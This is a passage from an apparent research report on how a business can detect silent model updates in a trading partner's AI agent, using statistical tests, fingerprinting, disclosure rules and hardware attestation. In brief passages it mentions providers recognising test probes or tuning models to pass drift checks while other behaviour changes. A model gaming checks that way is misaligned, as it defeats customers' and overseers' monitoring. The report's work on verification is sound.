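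Model equality testing, the earlier approach, compares longer pieces of text. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the customer collects one batch of about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the API, and another batch of the same size from a reference, such as the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. The customer then counts the positions at which pairs of replies match. If replies match more within each batch than across the two, the batches probably came from different models.

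In simulations, the test caught a median of 77.4% of changes such as lower numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published. On one task, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A deployer can also use prompts from its own business, so the supplier could test the model on old price negotiations.

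Passing the test is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged than failing is that it has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to models, warns that passing doesn't certify that the seller serves the right model. The test covers only the prompts that the customer tried.

Faults that affect only some requests are also harder to find. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to which the model reliably gives the same answers, right or wrong. An audit with this method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints as inconsistent with the model they were supposed to serve. In simulations, the method caught 95% of cases in which a provider sent as little as 15% of requests to another model. One of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its worst and fewer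 at other times.

A supplier may not want an alarm for every small change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) lets the customer choose a behaviour, score it from 0 to 1 and set how much change to tolerate. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each prompt that the new model's scores will differ from the old model's. If the difference is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The customer can therefore check the stake after every prompt and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. In experiments on toxic language and translation, the test took hundreds of prompts to detect a change. A supplier could apply the same test to the size of the discounts its agent offers.

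With an hourly test, the supplier would probably have learned of its overnight model swap within about a day, for a few dollars a year at most. The buyer would still depend on the supplier to run the test and pass on the result. If the buyer knew which model and host the supplier used, it could test the same endpoint itself, but it wouldn't see changes to the supplier's system prompt.

### What a conversation gives away

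White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, come closest to the buyer's situation. They trained a classifier to predict whether two ordinary conversations involved the same agent. The conversations covered 70 topics, including customer support and negotiation. In the main test, the two agents always ran on the same model and could differ only in their system prompts, none of which had been used in training. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.77 with one conversation from each agent, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with fifty.

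A buyer who orders weekly needs almost a year to collect fifty conversations after an update. Collecting five takes just over a month, but leaves the buyer much less certain whether the model has changed.

A change of model may be easier to notice than a change of prompt. White and colleagues used word choice and punctuation to identify which of six models had written a conversation, and were right 98% of the time. They told apart two sizes of the same open model with 95% accuracy. But the method needs about a thousand labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, and the study didn't compare successive versions of one model, which may write more alike.

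The classifier could also tell five airlines' public chatbots apart, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.93 after the researchers had removed the airlines' names and flight details. This is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, but distinguishing different companies' assistants is probably easier than noticing an update to a single assistant that keeps its prompt, tools and tasks.

Explicit protocols remove some of these clues. If the supplier's agent sends only a price, a quantity and a unit in fixed fields, it has hardly any style to recognise, so the buyer has to judge by its actions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls this "blind" fingerprinting, and mentions earlier work that used the actions and timings a website had recorded to identify which of 14 models was running a browsing agent.

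### How many rounds a change takes to show

Suppose the buyer watches only whether the supplier cooperates. The old model cooperates in 70% of rounds, the new one in 50%, and each round is independent of the others. The buyer keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. After each round, it adds the natural logarithm of the move's probability under the new rate divided by its probability under the old:

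- If the supplier cooperates, it adds ln(0.5/0.7), or −0.34.
- If the supplier defects, it adds ln(0.5/0.3), or +0.51.

The buyer resets the total to zero whenever it would drop below zero, so that a long good record can't hide a later change. The buyer raises the alarm when the total reaches ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which means the recent moves are 1,000 times as likely under the new rate as under the old. An unchanged supplier would trigger the alarm by chance no more than about once in 1,000 rounds.

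Statisticians call this procedure CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Its speed depends on how much evidence an average round provides once the new model is running. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, of the new behaviour from the old. It is zero if the two models act identically, and it grows as they diverge:

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

The expected delay is roughly the evidence needed divided by the evidence per round:

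Delay ≈ ln(1,000)/D ≈ 6.9/0.087 ≈ 79 rounds

If the new model cooperates in only 6% of rounds, about the rate Affonso measured for GPT-5 Mini, D is 0.93 and the delay is about 7 rounds. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts how Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are very rare. With numbers like these, the formula gives only an estimate. The threshold of 6.9 is also higher than necessary for the smaller fall. A buyer who lowered it to get exactly one false alarm per 1,000 rounds could notice that fall in perhaps half the time.

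The table converts the estimates into calendar time for a weekly buyer and for an agent that makes 2,000 trades a day with one partner.

| Trades | False alarms | Fall to 50% | Fall to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | One in 19 years | 79 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 2,000 a day | Two a day | 57 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2,000 a day | One a year | Just under 2 hours | 10 minutes |

The fast trader can set a much stricter limit on false alarms. Cutting them from two a day to one a year only doubles the detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. The weekly buyer would need a year and a half to notice the smaller fall. `deepseek-chat` got a new release about every ten weeks, so a supplier on that alias could have changed models another seven times by then.

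One false alarm in 19 years is a far stricter standard than a weekly buyer needs if an alarm only leads it to ask the supplier a question. If the buyer instead asked after any three defections in a row, the old model would trigger a question about once every 51 weeks. The average wait before asking would be 14 weeks after the cooperation rate fell to 50%, and between three and four weeks after it fell to 6%. A crude rule like this is probably the better choice when trades are infrequent and false alarms do little harm.

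The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows both rates, but it can only guess the new one. If it sets up the test for a fall to 6% and the real fall is to 50%, the average round lowers the total, and the alarm may not sound for a very long time. A test set up for 50% still detects a fall to 6%, but in about 15 rounds instead of 7. So the buyer should set up the test for the smallest change it cares about.

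Real detectors can perform much worse than the theory allows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the same mathematics to detecting when a model starts making things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens, but the best detectors took 11 to 13 and caught fewer than a third of the cases. Much of the gap arose because the learned score used less than a quarter of the information in the data.

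### False alarms and moving baselines

Random variation alone produces many false alarms if a buyer watches enough partners. A buyer that orders once a week from each of 200 suppliers, with one false alarm per 1,000 orders, gets a false alarm about every five weeks.

Other false alarms have real causes other than an update. The supplier may be short of steel, or the buyer may have started ordering a kind of part that the supplier's agent has always handled differently. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that exchanges with a deployed model aren't independent draws, since each depends on the history, the user and the tools. White and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing only conversations on the same topic. A buyer could similarly restrict its test to routine reorders.

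A buyer can easily mistake the effect of an update to its own agent for a change in the supplier's. Suppose the supplier's agent cooperates 90% of the time after the buyer's agent cooperates and 5% of the time after the buyer's agent defects. If the buyer's agent cooperates in 90% of rounds, the supplier's agent cooperates in about 82%. If an update then reduces the buyer's rate to 60%, the supplier's rate drops to 56%, even though the supplier's agent hasn't changed. The buyer can avoid this mistake by calculating the supplier's rate separately for rounds after the buyer's agent cooperated and rounds after it defected. Those two rates would still be 90% and 5%.

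If alarms suggest that many suppliers changed in the same week, the buyer should first check whether it has updated its own agent. If it hasn't, the suppliers may share a model that has changed.

The buyer also has to decide what to count as normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) found in simulations that a fixed baseline taken from an early period flags ordinary learning as a fault. In the parts trade, it might raise an alarm because the supplier's agent has gradually learned what the buyer likes. A moving baseline, which the buyer recalculates from recent rounds, adapts to such learning but can miss a harmful change that happens slowly enough. Helm and colleagues suspect that no monitor can avoid this trade-off.

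Silent updates are usually sudden, which favours a moving baseline. But a provider that shifts traffic to a new version over several weeks produces a slow change, which a moving baseline can miss. Any change it misses then becomes part of the baseline. If the buyer uses the last 20 weekly orders, then 20 weeks after an update the baseline consists entirely of the new model's behaviour. Keeping a sample of old orders for an occasional comparison would guard against this, but would also raise some false alarms when the change comes from learning.

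### Putting test questions to a counterparty

A buyer might prefer to test the supplier's agent directly. *Say Shibboleth* describes LLMmap, a method that sends eight prepared questions to an application and uses a trained classifier to identify the model version from the answers. No technical barrier prevents a buyer's agent from sending such questions between orders.

Most tests designed for API customers would work badly for a buyer that can only exchange messages with a supplier's agent. The buyer can't set the temperature, ask for a single token or see any probabilities, and the supplier's system prompt affects every reply. An agent told to discuss only machine parts may refuse to answer general questions. Model equality testing needs about 250 replies. Weekly orders would take almost five years to produce that many, so the buyer would have to send extra messages, and the supplier would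 pay for the answers. The terms of service may also restrict such testing.

Test questions are also easy to recognise. A message consisting of the letter "x" stands out in a parts supplier's log. White and colleagues used only ordinary conversation because a person watching the agent could spot unusual probes and evade them. Chauvin and colleagues note that a model provider could also recognise their one-token requests and keep answering those consistently while changing everything else. They think this would be risky, since customers might discover the inconsistency elsewhere and trust the provider less than if it had simply made an undisclosed update.

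The supplier's agent may also save odd questions in its memory and treat the buyer more warily afterwards. The buyer might then mistake this wariness for a model update.

Questions with a business purpose avoid most of these difficulties. The buyer could ask for a quote on the same parts every month, in the same words. The price may change for ordinary reasons, but the quote's wording, order of figures and conditions should stay fairly stable.

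## What counterparties are told about the model behind an agent

The buyer would need far fewer tests if someone told it when the supplier's model changed. That takes two notices, one from the model's provider to the supplier and one from the supplier to the buyer. Providers' documentation and the standards that agents use to describe themselves are public, so there is direct evidence on both steps. But no study has measured how companies or their agents react to such notices, so arguments about the effects of disclosure are mostly theoretical.

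### What providers tell their customers

Abraham and Bucknall examined the first step with their Silent Updates Scorecard, released in August 2026. They assessed nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations, and seven hosts on four separate questions. Providers averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

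One person scored all the providers and linked each score to a public document or an API response. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so the study can't show how often two raters would agree. The table lists some of the results.

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that contain a version or date | 9 |
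| A public change log | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Notes on how a particular version's behaviour changed | 3 or 4 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently call | 2 |
| A change log that software can read | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

The fourth row is uncertain because the paper's text gives four providers and the code in the same sentence gives three. On either count, most providers log new models and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour, so a supplier could read its provider's log every week and still not learn that its agent had become quicker to refuse orders.

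Only two providers publish a log that software can read. A supplier that uses any other provider couldn't easily automate notices of changes to its customers, because someone would have to read the log and decide what mattered.

The zero in the last row doesn't mean that providers neglect safety tests. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced which results. A supplier that had pinned `gpt-5-2025-08-07` could not assure the buyer that the published results applied to that snapshot.

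Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot check whether the API serves the model Anthropic tested.

Chatbots have a similar disclosure gap. None of the seven providers that offer both a chatbot and an API disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses, so the supplier can't confirm that its agent uses the same model its staff tried in the chatbot.

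### Limits on outside testing

A customer that doesn't trust the documentation could run its own tests, but its contract may restrict them. Abraham and Bucknall found such restrictions at six of the nine providers. Cohere's terms most explicitly forbid this, ruling out use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause in July 2025, and news reports at the time mentioned benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns.

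The count of six probably overstates the problem for ordinary customers. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but a parts supplier that sends one letter an hour to check for updates is not building a rival model. Cohere's clause could still affect the supplier because it mentions benchmarking separately from competition.

In this small sample, providers with better documentation were not more likely to let others check it through benchmarking. Cohere earned the highest share of the points available to it, 62.9%, but does not allow benchmarking. Only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 do, and two of those three had the lowest scores.

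Providers have some reason for these clauses, since a competitor can train its own model on large numbers of their model's answers. A cap on requests would remove much of that risk while still allowing a small hourly check.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition would exclude the supplier and the buyer, who want to test the model because they trade through it. They could still benefit if researchers published their results.

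### What an agent card reveals

If the supplier does know that its model has changed, the obvious place to tell the buyer is its public A2A agent card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to state the agent's name, description, version, skills and technical interfaces, but it defines no field for the model. The optional `provider` field names the company that offers the agent, here the parts supplier, rather than the model's developer.

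The required `version` field describes the agent as a whole and holds a value such as "1.0.0". The supplier chooses the number and does not have to change it when the model changes. But the specification does require an error when versions of A2A itself do not match.

Some software makes it easy to change an agent's model without changing anything else. Mia-Platform's *Model*, a documentation page for companies that run agents, explains that each agent refers to its model by a name in a catalogue. A company can switch the underlying model by editing the catalogue entry, "without touching any Agent". This is convenient for the company, but it removes an occasion when someone might have remembered to update the agent's card.

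Caching the card, a common way to save network traffic, can give the buyer false reassurance. A2A recommends that the buyer's agent keep a copy of the card until the copy expires. The agent then asks the supplier's server whether the card has changed, and includes a tag that the server earlier computed from the card's version number or contents. If the supplier has changed the model but not the card, the tag still matches and the server replies that the card has not changed, even though the agent behind it may now be quite different.

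Even if the supplier raises the version number, the buyer's agent finds out only when it next fetches the card. A2A supports notifications about a task's progress but has no standard notification for changes to a card.

A company can sign its card so that others can detect tampering, but the signature doesn't reveal a silent update. It remains valid after the update because nobody has altered the text it covers. As Ghumare explains, the signature protects the card's integrity, and the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

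### Why the model is missing, and where it could go

A2A leaves out these details on purpose, under a principle called "opaque execution". Some deployers explicitly follow this approach. For example, Storyteq, which makes marketing software, tells developers not to expect its agents' cards to list the model they use.

The supplier may have good reasons to keep its model private. It might have spent months learning which cheap model can handle routine orders and which disputes need an expensive one, and a competitor could copy the result from a detailed card. Software companies also normally hide internal parts so that they can replace them without disturbing customers.

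That last argument works best when the replacement doesn't affect what customers receive. A company can usually switch databases without its customers noticing, but a new language model may bargain harder or read "12" differently, which affects the buyer even if the buyer isn't told the model's name.

The current version of A2A already lets two companies share this information if both want to. They could define an extension to the agent's card that holds the model's name and the date it last changed. If the supplier wanted to tell only its regular customers, it could put the name in A2A's extended card, which an agent shows only to parties that have logged in. An agent that uses a router could name the model behind each message in that message's metadata.

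### Registries and draft standards

A registry could pass on changes to everyone who deals with an agent, but A2A has no standard registry. Naming the model is optional in other formats too. The agent record in AGNTCY's *Package*, a reference for an open-source directory of agents, includes "Version of the agent" but has no core field for the model, though an extension can list an agent's models.

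Several people have submitted draft proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed, so these drafts don't yet represent agreement. One of them, *Agent Registry (AREG)*, argues that the field lacks even a standard vocabulary for stating that a specific version of an agent has been published or retracted.

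The most relevant draft is *Registration and Discovery Extension for Multi-Model Agents*, by Zhu of China Mobile (2026). Because one agent may route its requests among several models, the draft proposes a registry entry that lists each model's type, version, capability, speed, cost and availability.

If the parts supplier changed its model, its agent would send the registry a `MODEL_UPDATED` message. The registry would update the entry and, if necessary, notify affected customers. A separate `MODEL_DEGRADED` message would report that a model had entered a degraded state, which could cover some of the serving faults that customers now have to discover themselves.

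The buyer could still miss an update. Zhu recommends these steps but doesn't require them, and a registry may ignore the list of models. If a provider moves an alias without telling the supplier, the supplier's agent has nothing to report. The draft is also meant to help customers find an agent with suitable speed, cost and ability, but two models with the same ratings for all three could differ greatly in how often they cooperate.

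To protect trade secrets, Zhu recommends showing models' identities only to authorised customers and describing capabilities in general terms where possible. The IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) describes a signed card that reveals different details depending on who asks. The supplier could use such a card to show its model's name to an established customer and hide it from a stranger, though the customer could still pass the name on.

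Other work concerns who an agent is and what it may do. The US standards institute NIST has sought comments on how companies should identify and authorise agents. The IETF's *AID-1* (2026) points out that a model's name doesn't by itself establish a trusted identity. Likewise, the buyer can know exactly which company's agent it is dealing with but not know which model is answering.

### IDs and labels for agents

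*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for one instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session. The ID would carry or link to facts about the instance, much as an aircraft's tail number links a particular plane to its maintenance history. These facts could include safety documentation, past incidents and a dated version, such as the GPT-4 of 9 April 2024.

The proposal names other AI systems among the recipients. An agent would send its ID with its messages, so the buyer's agent would receive it without searching for a card or change log. The ID could also include the system prompt. Because a prompt may contain private information, Chan and colleagues suggest revealing only what the other side needs. For example, the parts supplier could disclose that it had edited its pricing instructions without revealing its lowest price.

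A trading agent with months of memory isn't quite a chat session. Chan and colleagues mention that an identifier could refer to an instance during a particular period. Each model update could then end one identifier and start another, and the buyer's agent would see immediately that something had changed.

The buyer can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, it comes from its claimed author, and it belongs to the agent in question. Encryption and digital signatures can help ensure all three, but the buyer must also trust the author. If the supplier writes its own ID and forgets to update it, the signature only proves that the outdated information came from the supplier.

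In *AgentFacts*, Grogan (2025) tries to reduce this dependence by having outside authorities sign the parts of an agent's description that they have checked. A security company might vouch for the agent's security controls and a compliance consultancy for its knowledge of regulations. The description, which Grogan compares to a nutrition label, has ten sections, one of which covers the underlying model, including its provider, version, fine-tuning and safety evaluations.

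Each fact on the label can have its own expiry date. If the entry for the model lasted a week, and someone checked the model before each renewal, the buyer's information would never be more than a week old. This might require many checks, since every supplier would need one each week even if its model changed only once a year. The entry might also be vague. Grogan, for example, describes a financial agent's model only as a fine-tuned version of a leading foundation model.

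Mandatory IDs could shut out small companies or private users who can't easily provide them. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions. They would still let agents without IDs use services, although a payment service might limit how many requests those agents make.

### Which changes to disclose

Someone also has to decide which changes are important enough to report. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with a different duty for the provider.

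| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a filter, the router, tools or similar parts | Log the change within a set period |

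The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows when it has edited a component. It would have covered OpenAI's Sunday-night change to ChatGPT's system prompt in 2025. But it would also produce notices about edits that affect no one. The drift trigger responds to actual behaviour, but only on the chosen prompts. A test set about science and coding would probably not detect that a model had started writing "the best I can do" in its opening offers.

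Providers could also tune a model to give stable answers on the test set while its other behavior changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. They expect providers to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. They reply that companies in aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have to disclose and re-evaluate changes, although the risks there are different.

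These triggers apply mainly to companies that serve models through an API. If the parts supplier adds a line about protecting margins to its system prompt, the model provider has changed nothing, so it has no update to disclose. The buyer would need a similar promise from the supplier.

The buyer could receive more notices than it can read. Suppose it has 200 suppliers whose models each change about 0.86 times a year, the rate for the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. It would receive about 172 notices a year, or three a week, which one person could easily read. The component trigger might produce far more. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code and reversed or fixed all three, for a total of six changes in 47 days. If all 200 suppliers changed their agents at that pace, the buyer would receive about 25 notices a day and would probably stop reading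 them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and to share certain information with businesses that build AI systems on those models. The Act allows the model companies to protect trade secrets when they share this information. The accompanying code of practice calls on signatories to revise their documentation when a model changes.

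These duties do not extend to the buyer. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues note that those people may still not know which system it is. The rule also applies to people who deal with the system directly, so it does little for a buyer whose own agent handles the conversation.

Even for providers, the law is vague about which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall found that current frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them clearly. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Editing a system prompt requires no training, so such a threshold would never cover it, however much the agent's behaviour changed.

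California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which leaves much of the decision to them. The law is about catastrophic risks, so an update that only makes a model demand higher prices would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. Neither law gives a buyer the right to be told when its supplier's agent changes.

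For now, a buyer that wants such notices generally has to negotiate for them. This is easiest in what Reid and colleagues call "federated governance", where several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. A marketplace operator could require every member to report model changes, and remove those that didn't. On the open internet, where no authority can set such a rule, the buyer would need a separate agreement with each supplier.

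A contract can only require the supplier to report what it knows. If the supplier uses a model alias, it could promise to forward its provider's announcements within a day. To promise more, it would have to pin its model or test it regularly.

### Naming the version compared with announcing a change

The simplest notice would tell the buyer only that the supplier's agent changed on a certain date. This keeps the model's identity secret, and the buyer's agent can still ask whether "12" means boxes before it places another order. If the supplier sends the notice just after the switch, the buyer also won't know in advance which round is the last with the old model.

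A date also makes statistical tests faster. In the earlier example of a supplier whose cooperation rate fell from 70% to 50%, the buyer needed about 79 orders to notice, because it had to watch for a change that might come at any time. If it knows the date, it can run a single test on the orders that follow. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each notice. It then needs evidence of ln(20), or about 3.0, and each order supplies 0.087 on average:

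Delay ≈ ln(20)/0.087 ≈ 34 orders

For a fall to 6%, the notice cuts the delay from about seven orders to three. This comparison slightly favors the notice because the two tests limit false alarms in different ways. It still suggests that a notice giving only the date helps a buyer that orders once a week a good deal.

If a notice gives the new version as well as a date, the buyer could look up how that model behaves in published tests or keep separate ratings for each version. It could also merge notices about the same update. If 50 of its suppliers use the same alias, one update produces 50 notices, and the buyer can recognise them as a single event only if they name the model.

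Model names help most when the buyer has to trace a fault. Suppose several suppliers start sending single parts instead of boxes in the same week. If they all report the same new model, the buyer has a likely cause within minutes and can warn its other suppliers that use it. If they reported only update dates, the buyer would know that they had changed at the same time but would have to ask each one why.

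The same knowledge can help a counterparty take advantage of the agent. In the shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a product title tuned to one model worked much less well on buyers running another. A seller that knew each buyer's model could show each buyer the most effective title. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who knows a system is easy to attack can take extra precautions, but an attacker could use the same information to choose a target.

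Keeping the model's name secret gives the agent's owner only limited protection. A determined attacker may still identify the model from its writing style, as White and colleagues did, although disclosing the name would save the attacker that work.

Owners of cheaper models have another reason to object. Some customers might refuse to deal with them, even for simple orders that a small model handles well. Others might seek them out because, given the results of Project Deal, a buyer that knew a supplier was using Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than Opus 4.5 could expect to bargain more successfully. Suppliers might respond by paying for a stronger model than their orders require.

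From the counterparty's point of view, this looks like an argument for disclosure. If the people with Haiku agents had known that the other side's agent was a stronger negotiator, they could have upgraded their own agents or checked the larger deals themselves. Consent to a deal means less when one side doesn't know about such an advantage.

A reasonable compromise would be to give every counterparty a dated notice of each model update, but reveal the version only to regular customers, or to an investigator after something goes wrong. This would keep most of the benefit of full disclosure for tracing faults and make it harder for a stranger to exploit a known weakness. It would do less for fairness, because a one-off customer would still not know how strong the other side's agent was.

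Competition might lead some suppliers to disclose their models even if no rule requires it. Suppose four suppliers use models that would make an order worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 to the buyer. If none of them names its model, the buyer expects the average, $70, so the best supplier gains by naming its model. The average for the other three is then $60, so the second-best gains by naming its model too, and the same reasoning applies to the third. Only the worst supplier stays silent, and the buyer can infer from this that its model is the worst. Economists worked out this argument in the early 1980s, but it assumes that nobody can lie successfully. If the buyer can't check which model an agent runs, the worst supplier can claim to use the best one.

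## Proving which model an agent runs

A supplier that names its agent's model may be lying or mistaken. If the supplier uses a commercial API, each reply includes a model name, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that the provider fills in that field and outsiders can't check it. A signature on the supplier's statement, like one on an agent card, would prove only who made the statement.

Better evidence can come from hardware that reports which software it is running, or from a cryptographic proof that a particular model computed a particular reply. Researchers have built and timed both, but none of the studies below tested either on two trading agents before and after a silent update. The studies consist of designs, measurements of overhead and one simulation.

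### From a claim to signed evidence

Suppose the supplier runs its own copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone can download. It first computes a hash of the model, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

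The supplier hashes the weights and the system prompt separately. Large models come in several files, and both sides have to combine them in the same way to get the same hash. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of model replies. It allows three methods of combining the files, one of which is to hash a list of their individual hashes.

A hash that the supplier simply reports is an unproven claim, so the supplier loads the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and that cloud companies rent them as "confidential computing".

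When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software inside it to produce a measurement. The hardware then signs the measurement with a protected key to produce an attestation. The manufacturer's certificates show that the key belongs to genuine equipment.

The measurement may cover only the program and not the weights it loads later. In that case, the buyer needs to know that the program correctly hashes the weights and prompt as it loads them. Someone the buyer trusts has to inspect the program's code once, and the measurement then shows that the supplier is running that code.

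An old attestation still has a valid signature after an update. To stop the supplier from reusing one, the buyer's agent sends a random number, called a challenge or nonce, which the new attestation must contain. The buyer's agent has to choose the number because the supplier could have prepared an attestation in advance with a number of its own.

The program also creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the attestation includes the public half. The buyer can then check that later messages come from the measured program, not from another machine reusing its attestation.

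### One handshake, before and after an update

On an ordinary Monday, the exchange between the two agents could go like this:

1. The buyer's agent connects and sends a challenge of 32 random bytes.
2. The supplier's program gets an attestation from the hardware that contains the program's measurement, the challenge and the program's public key.
3. The program signs a message that gives the hashes of its weights and system prompt, and sends it with the attestation.
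4. The buyer's agent checks both signatures and the challenge. It also checks that the hardware's firmware is up to date and that nobody has left the TEE in debug mode. Then it compares the measurement and the two hashes with its list of known versions.
5. If everything matches, the buyer's agent sends the order. The supplier's program signs every reply with the same key.

The buyer can fill in the hash of the weights on its list by downloading the published model and hashing it. It can't hash the prompt, which is secret, so it stores the prompt's hash from the previous week and checks only whether it has changed.

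Suppose the supplier switches to Qwen3-32B on Sunday night. On Monday the buyer's agent sends a new challenge, so the supplier can't reuse last week's attestation, and the new attestation contains a different hash for the weights. The buyer's agent finds this hash on its list and learns of the update before it places an order, whereas the statistical test in the earlier example needed about 79 orders. If the hash weren't on the list, the buyer's agent could hold the order for a person to review.

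Separate hashes also show which part changed:

| Change at the supplier | Program | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Same | New | Same |
| New line about profit margins | Same | Same | New |
| New harness | New | Same | Same |
| New entry in the agent's memory | Same | Same | Same |

When the harness changes, the buyer can't rely on the other two hashes until someone has inspected the new harness, because it reports them.

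A handshake shows only what was running when it took place. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) note in *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* that an agent's model, tools and prompt can change while the underlying software stays the same, and usually change more often than the software does. They describe attestation during connection setup, immediately afterwards, or repeatedly while the connection stays open. If two agents keep one connection open for months, the buyer should ask for a new attestation before each order.

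*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a similar check across organisations. Before an agent runs, the system compares its model, tools and prompt hash with approved values, and refuses to run the agent if any differ. It checks only once, when a request first arrives, so if the supplier's agent passed the order on to a warehouse agent, the system would not check the warehouse agent. The simulation compares values within a single process and has no signed reports, so it tests how a system might use the evidence but not whether the evidence is sound.

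A small buyer may not want to keep track of firmware versions and approved programs. It could send each attestation to a specialist, but the specialist would then learn who trades with whom. Or the supplier could get a certificate from the specialist in advance and show it to every customer. This is faster, but the certificate would not reveal updates made after it was issued.

The supplier can demand an attestation from the buyer in return, even if they use different brands of hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system that lets TEEs on Intel and AMD processors check each other.

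### Four proposed formats

Companies that have never dealt with each other need a common format for this evidence. Four Internet-Drafts propose one, but none is a standard, and three have expired after their six-month limit. Most of the drafts build on the Entity Attestation Token, an existing IETF standard for signed statements about a device or program. Each field in a token is called a claim.

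*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), the earliest proposal, defines eight claims that cover the agent's identity, abilities and limits, its component modules, and endorsements from outside authorities. The `model_fingerprint` claim can hold either a hash or an identifier, so a supplier could satisfy it with a plain model name. The `dynamic_proof` claim holds the answer to a challenge or some other outside check.

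*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines thirteen claims, including a hash of the model's weights and architecture. An agent that uses several models has a separate entry for each, which would suit a supplier that routes easy orders to a cheap model. The draft does not cover prompts or tools but lists them as possible later additions.

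Tsyrulnikov's format produces a signed receipt for each reply, containing hashes of the model, the request and the reply, and a reference to the attestation. The draft sorts its eighteen claims by how far a reader can check them. The model's name and version are "self-asserted", meaning only the program's signature supports them. A reader can compare the model's hash with a known one, but must compare the measurements with the attestation itself before they count as hardware evidence.

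In the March 2026 version of the draft, Tsyrulnikov called the model hash the cryptographic link between a receipt and a specific model. The July revision adds that the hash alone doesn't prove the program loaded that model. The receipts also don't cover graphics processors (GPUs), which usually do most of a large model's computation. The demonstration software enforces the full chain of checks only on Amazon's Nitro system.

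*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) specifies the messages of a handshake and requires a challenge in each one. The agent can prove that its configuration's hash matches an enrolled value without showing the configuration. But the draft lists replacing model weights after enrolment among the changes the protocol doesn't detect, so catching a silent update would require combining it with another method.

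| Draft | Evidence about the model | System prompt | Challenge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
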